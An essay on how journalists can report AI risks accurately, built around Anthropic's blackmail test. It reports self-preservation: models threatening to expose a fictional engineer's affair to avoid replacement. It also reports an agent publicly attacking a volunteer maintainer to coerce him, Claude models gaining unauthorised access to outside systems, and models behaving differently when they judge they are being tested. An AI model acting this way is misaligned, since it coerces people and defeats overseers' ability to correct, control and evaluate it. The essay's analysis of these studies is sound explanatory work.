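*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists recurring faults from an analysis of more than 50 articles in major publications. The most frequent were treating AI as an agent, using misleading pictures, exaggerating, repeating publicity terms, and omitting or playing down limitations, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*, a report of a talk by Kapoor to science writers.

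Kapoor's talk discussed a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its original accuracy scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When researchers tested it on nearly 30,000 patients in 2021, it scored 0.63. A reporter who had repeated the original scores would have exaggerated the tool's benefit and understated the risk to patients whose doctors relied on it.

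The journalist Garance Burke, who worked on the Associated Press's guidance on AI, suggests questions that would help reporters catch many such errors. She told the Reuters Institute that they should ask how a system works, how well it performs, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm.

In their 2022 checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan warned against describing AI as acting without human supervision, or implying that it soon might. That was good advice about the software of the time, but AI agents now do act with little supervision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a change to a widely used plotting program. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to press him to reverse the decision. A reporter who avoided saying that the agent did this would understate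 what happened. A better test now is whether the reporter can say what the system did, what permissions it had and who gave them.

A reporter also has to say how strong the evidence is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, grades the evidence for each risk mainly by type, distinguishing observed harms from the results of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It also lists gaps in the evidence. The table gives some of its judgements, which are based on evidence published before December 2025.

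| Risk | In tests and experiments | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI text can change beliefs as effectively as text written by people | Documented, but not widespread |
| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in one competition | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI |
| Biological weapons | Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | Unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials still stops people |
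| Loss of control | Models more often distinguish tests from real use | Current systems lacked the necessary abilities |

A reader who sees only the left-hand column will think the dangers are already here, while one who sees only the right-hand column may think the tests mean nothing. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because governments may adopt useless rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Journalists face a similar dilemma whenever a laboratory produces an alarming result.

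### The blackmail test

Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which researchers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new AI was more capable and shared the model's values.

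The researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84 per cent figure in its headline without the test conditions. Fortune reported that the test was fictional and highly contrived, and that it showed the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning.

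In June, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, with 100 runs for each model in each condition. In some runs, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and was also threatened with replacement. In others, it was only threatened with replacement, and in the control runs it had neither the conflicting goal nor the threat.

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat | Threat only | Neither |
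|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control runs show that the conflict or the threat caused the blackmail. The differences between models are harder to interpret, because the researchers had adjusted the wording to make two Claude models misbehave. Another company's model might have blackmailed more often if the wording had been adjusted for it. Fortune reported that DeepSeek-R1 had "the lowest" blackmail rate, at 79 per cent. That was the lowest rate among the five models in Anthropic's opening chart, but several of the other 11 models had far lower rates.

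The test could also have underestimated the problem. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 59 of the 107 runs (55%) where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 21 of the 324 runs (6%) where it wrote that it was in a test. But nobody knows whether such statements reflect what determines the model's behaviour.

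A month later, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of study in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic scientists collected impressive anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the animals. They found that research on scheming by AI often relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls, had no clear theory, and described models as if they had human intentions. They wrote that the blackmail study showed that models can produce harmful behaviour but revealed little about how often they would do so in less contrived situations.

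Anthropic's control runs address part of this criticism, but not the objection that the situations were contrived. Anthropic had already conceded much of that objection, writing that it didn't expect such scenarios to be common and knew of no real case. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Later models did much better on the test, but their results also need careful interpretation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it responded to the emails by continuing the story as an AI in fiction might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for misbehavior after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on scenarios like those in a test can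 improve a model's score without fixing the underlying fault. Anthropic also distrusted the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by Willison. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues found several other kinds of misconduct in new simulations designed to look for them.

### Three reports of the same result

Here are three ways to report the test, using what Anthropic had published by the end of June 2025. An alarmist might write:

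> Anthropic's newest AI will blackmail you to stay alive. Claude Opus 4 read an engineer's private emails, learned that he was having an affair and threatened to expose him. It did so 84 per cent of the time when it found out he was about to shut it down. AI from every other major company is just as ruthless. Millions of people already use these systems at work, and nobody knows how to control them.

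Someone who thought the whole affair was hype might write:

> No AI blackmailed anybody. Anthropic's researchers wrote a soap opera, planted an affair in some fake emails and left their chatbot no other way to avoid being replaced. Then they announced that it had followed the script. Some rival models didn't follow it. The stunt shows nothing about how AI behaves in real offices, only that Anthropic knows how to get its new product into the headlines.

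An accurate report could be just as short:

> In an invented scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in 84 per cent of runs. The researchers had left the AI only two options, blackmail or letting a better model replace it. In a similar test of 16 models, blackmail rates ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. Anthropic knows of no case in real use. These tests show that safety training can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail in real use.

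The alarmist writer never mentions that the engineer and his affair were fictional, so readers will picture a real victim. The dismissive writer is right that nobody was blackmailed, but then treats the result as worthless because it came from an experiment. Experiments can reveal risks without harming anyone, as crash tests with dummies do.

The phrase "will blackmail you" turns a result from one scenario into a prediction about the reader, although no model blackmailed anyone in the control runs. "84 per cent of the time" has the same fault, and "84 of every 100 runs" corrects it by making clear that the figure is a share of runs. The dismissive report gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether the model made the threat once or almost always.

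Only the alarmist report omits that the researchers had closed off the model's other options. The dismissive report includes this but adds that the model "followed the script", although nobody had told it to blackmail anyone. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37 per cent of runs after it was explicitly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage.

An accurate report gives the range of rates across other companies' models, rather than generalising from the highest, as alarmist writers do, or from the lowest, as dismissive writers do. It also avoids "ruthless", "to stay alive" and "refused to play along", which attribute motives to the models that the tests could not establish.

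The alarmist's last sentence claims without evidence that the danger is present in real offices. The claim that the test "tells us nothing" is also wrong, because the test showed that safety training had not reliably prevented the behaviour. The remark about headlines concerns Anthropic's motives, and the result would stand even if the remark is true.

The fourth sentence of the accurate report would need to change today. The agent's attack on the software volunteer was a real attempt at coercion, and in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. None of these incidents involved blackmail over a replacement, but "no case in real use" would now mislead readers.

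### Reporting the future without an event

The blackmail test got attention partly because Anthropic published it on the day it launched a product. A long-term risk rarely comes with a date, but a forecast can supply one. A useful report states the forecast, its deadline, the reasons for it and what would change the forecaster's mind. For Evan Hubinger's estimate, it might begin like this:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning superintelligence, puts the risk of AI causing human extinction by September 2036 at more than 10 per cent. He says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to have one. The figure is his judgement, and nobody can test it against past cases. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent.

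A reporter who quotes someone's estimate of an AI risk should ask what would change it. If the person would halve the estimate once outside researchers had tested a plan to reduce the risk, the reporter knows what to look for. If nothing could change it, the reporter should tell readers that too. Reporters should ask the same questions about promised benefits. An executive who predicts that AI will cure a disease should say by when, and which trial results would show that the work was behind schedule.

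Forecasters who disagree can be useful if they name signs to watch. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could continue at recent rates, slow because of shortages of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. A newspaper could report on those signs every year, much as it reports on inflation.

Changes in a risk assessment are also worth reporting. In a safety report on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A reporter can give both ratings and the reason for the change. But neither rating has a number attached, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

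### Two objections

Editors may reply, with some justification, that accuracy loses readers. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised clicks by 2.3 per cent. The experiments on uncertainty don't settle the matter because they measured trust, not whether people chose to read the article.

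The effect is small, however. One more negative word brings in another 23 people for every 1,000 who would have clicked anyway. A headline can also be accurate, negative and hard to ignore, such as "AI threatens to reveal affair in fictional test." A publication that depends on subscribers also has to consider how they feel later. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may react badly if they come to feel misled by estimates presented as certain.

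Scientists worry instead that balance gives weak claims equal standing. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half of their articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists overwhelmingly blamed humans. Blastland and colleagues' rule against false balance is meant to prevent this. A reporter should weight claims by the evidence for them, and say how many experts hold each view if anyone has surveyed them.

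Deciding how much space to give each side is easier for climate change than for AI. A reporter can give little space to the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, because employment data contradict it. No such data exist on whether AI will cause human extinction, and well-informed people disagree about the argument for how it could. Giving both sides space is fair in that case, provided the reporter explains which steps of the argument the two sides dispute. Sometimes the supposed sides largely agree. Anthropic and its critics at the AI Security Institute agreed that the blackmail test could not show how often AI would blackmail people in the real world, so a reporter who presented them as opponents would have invented much of the dispute.
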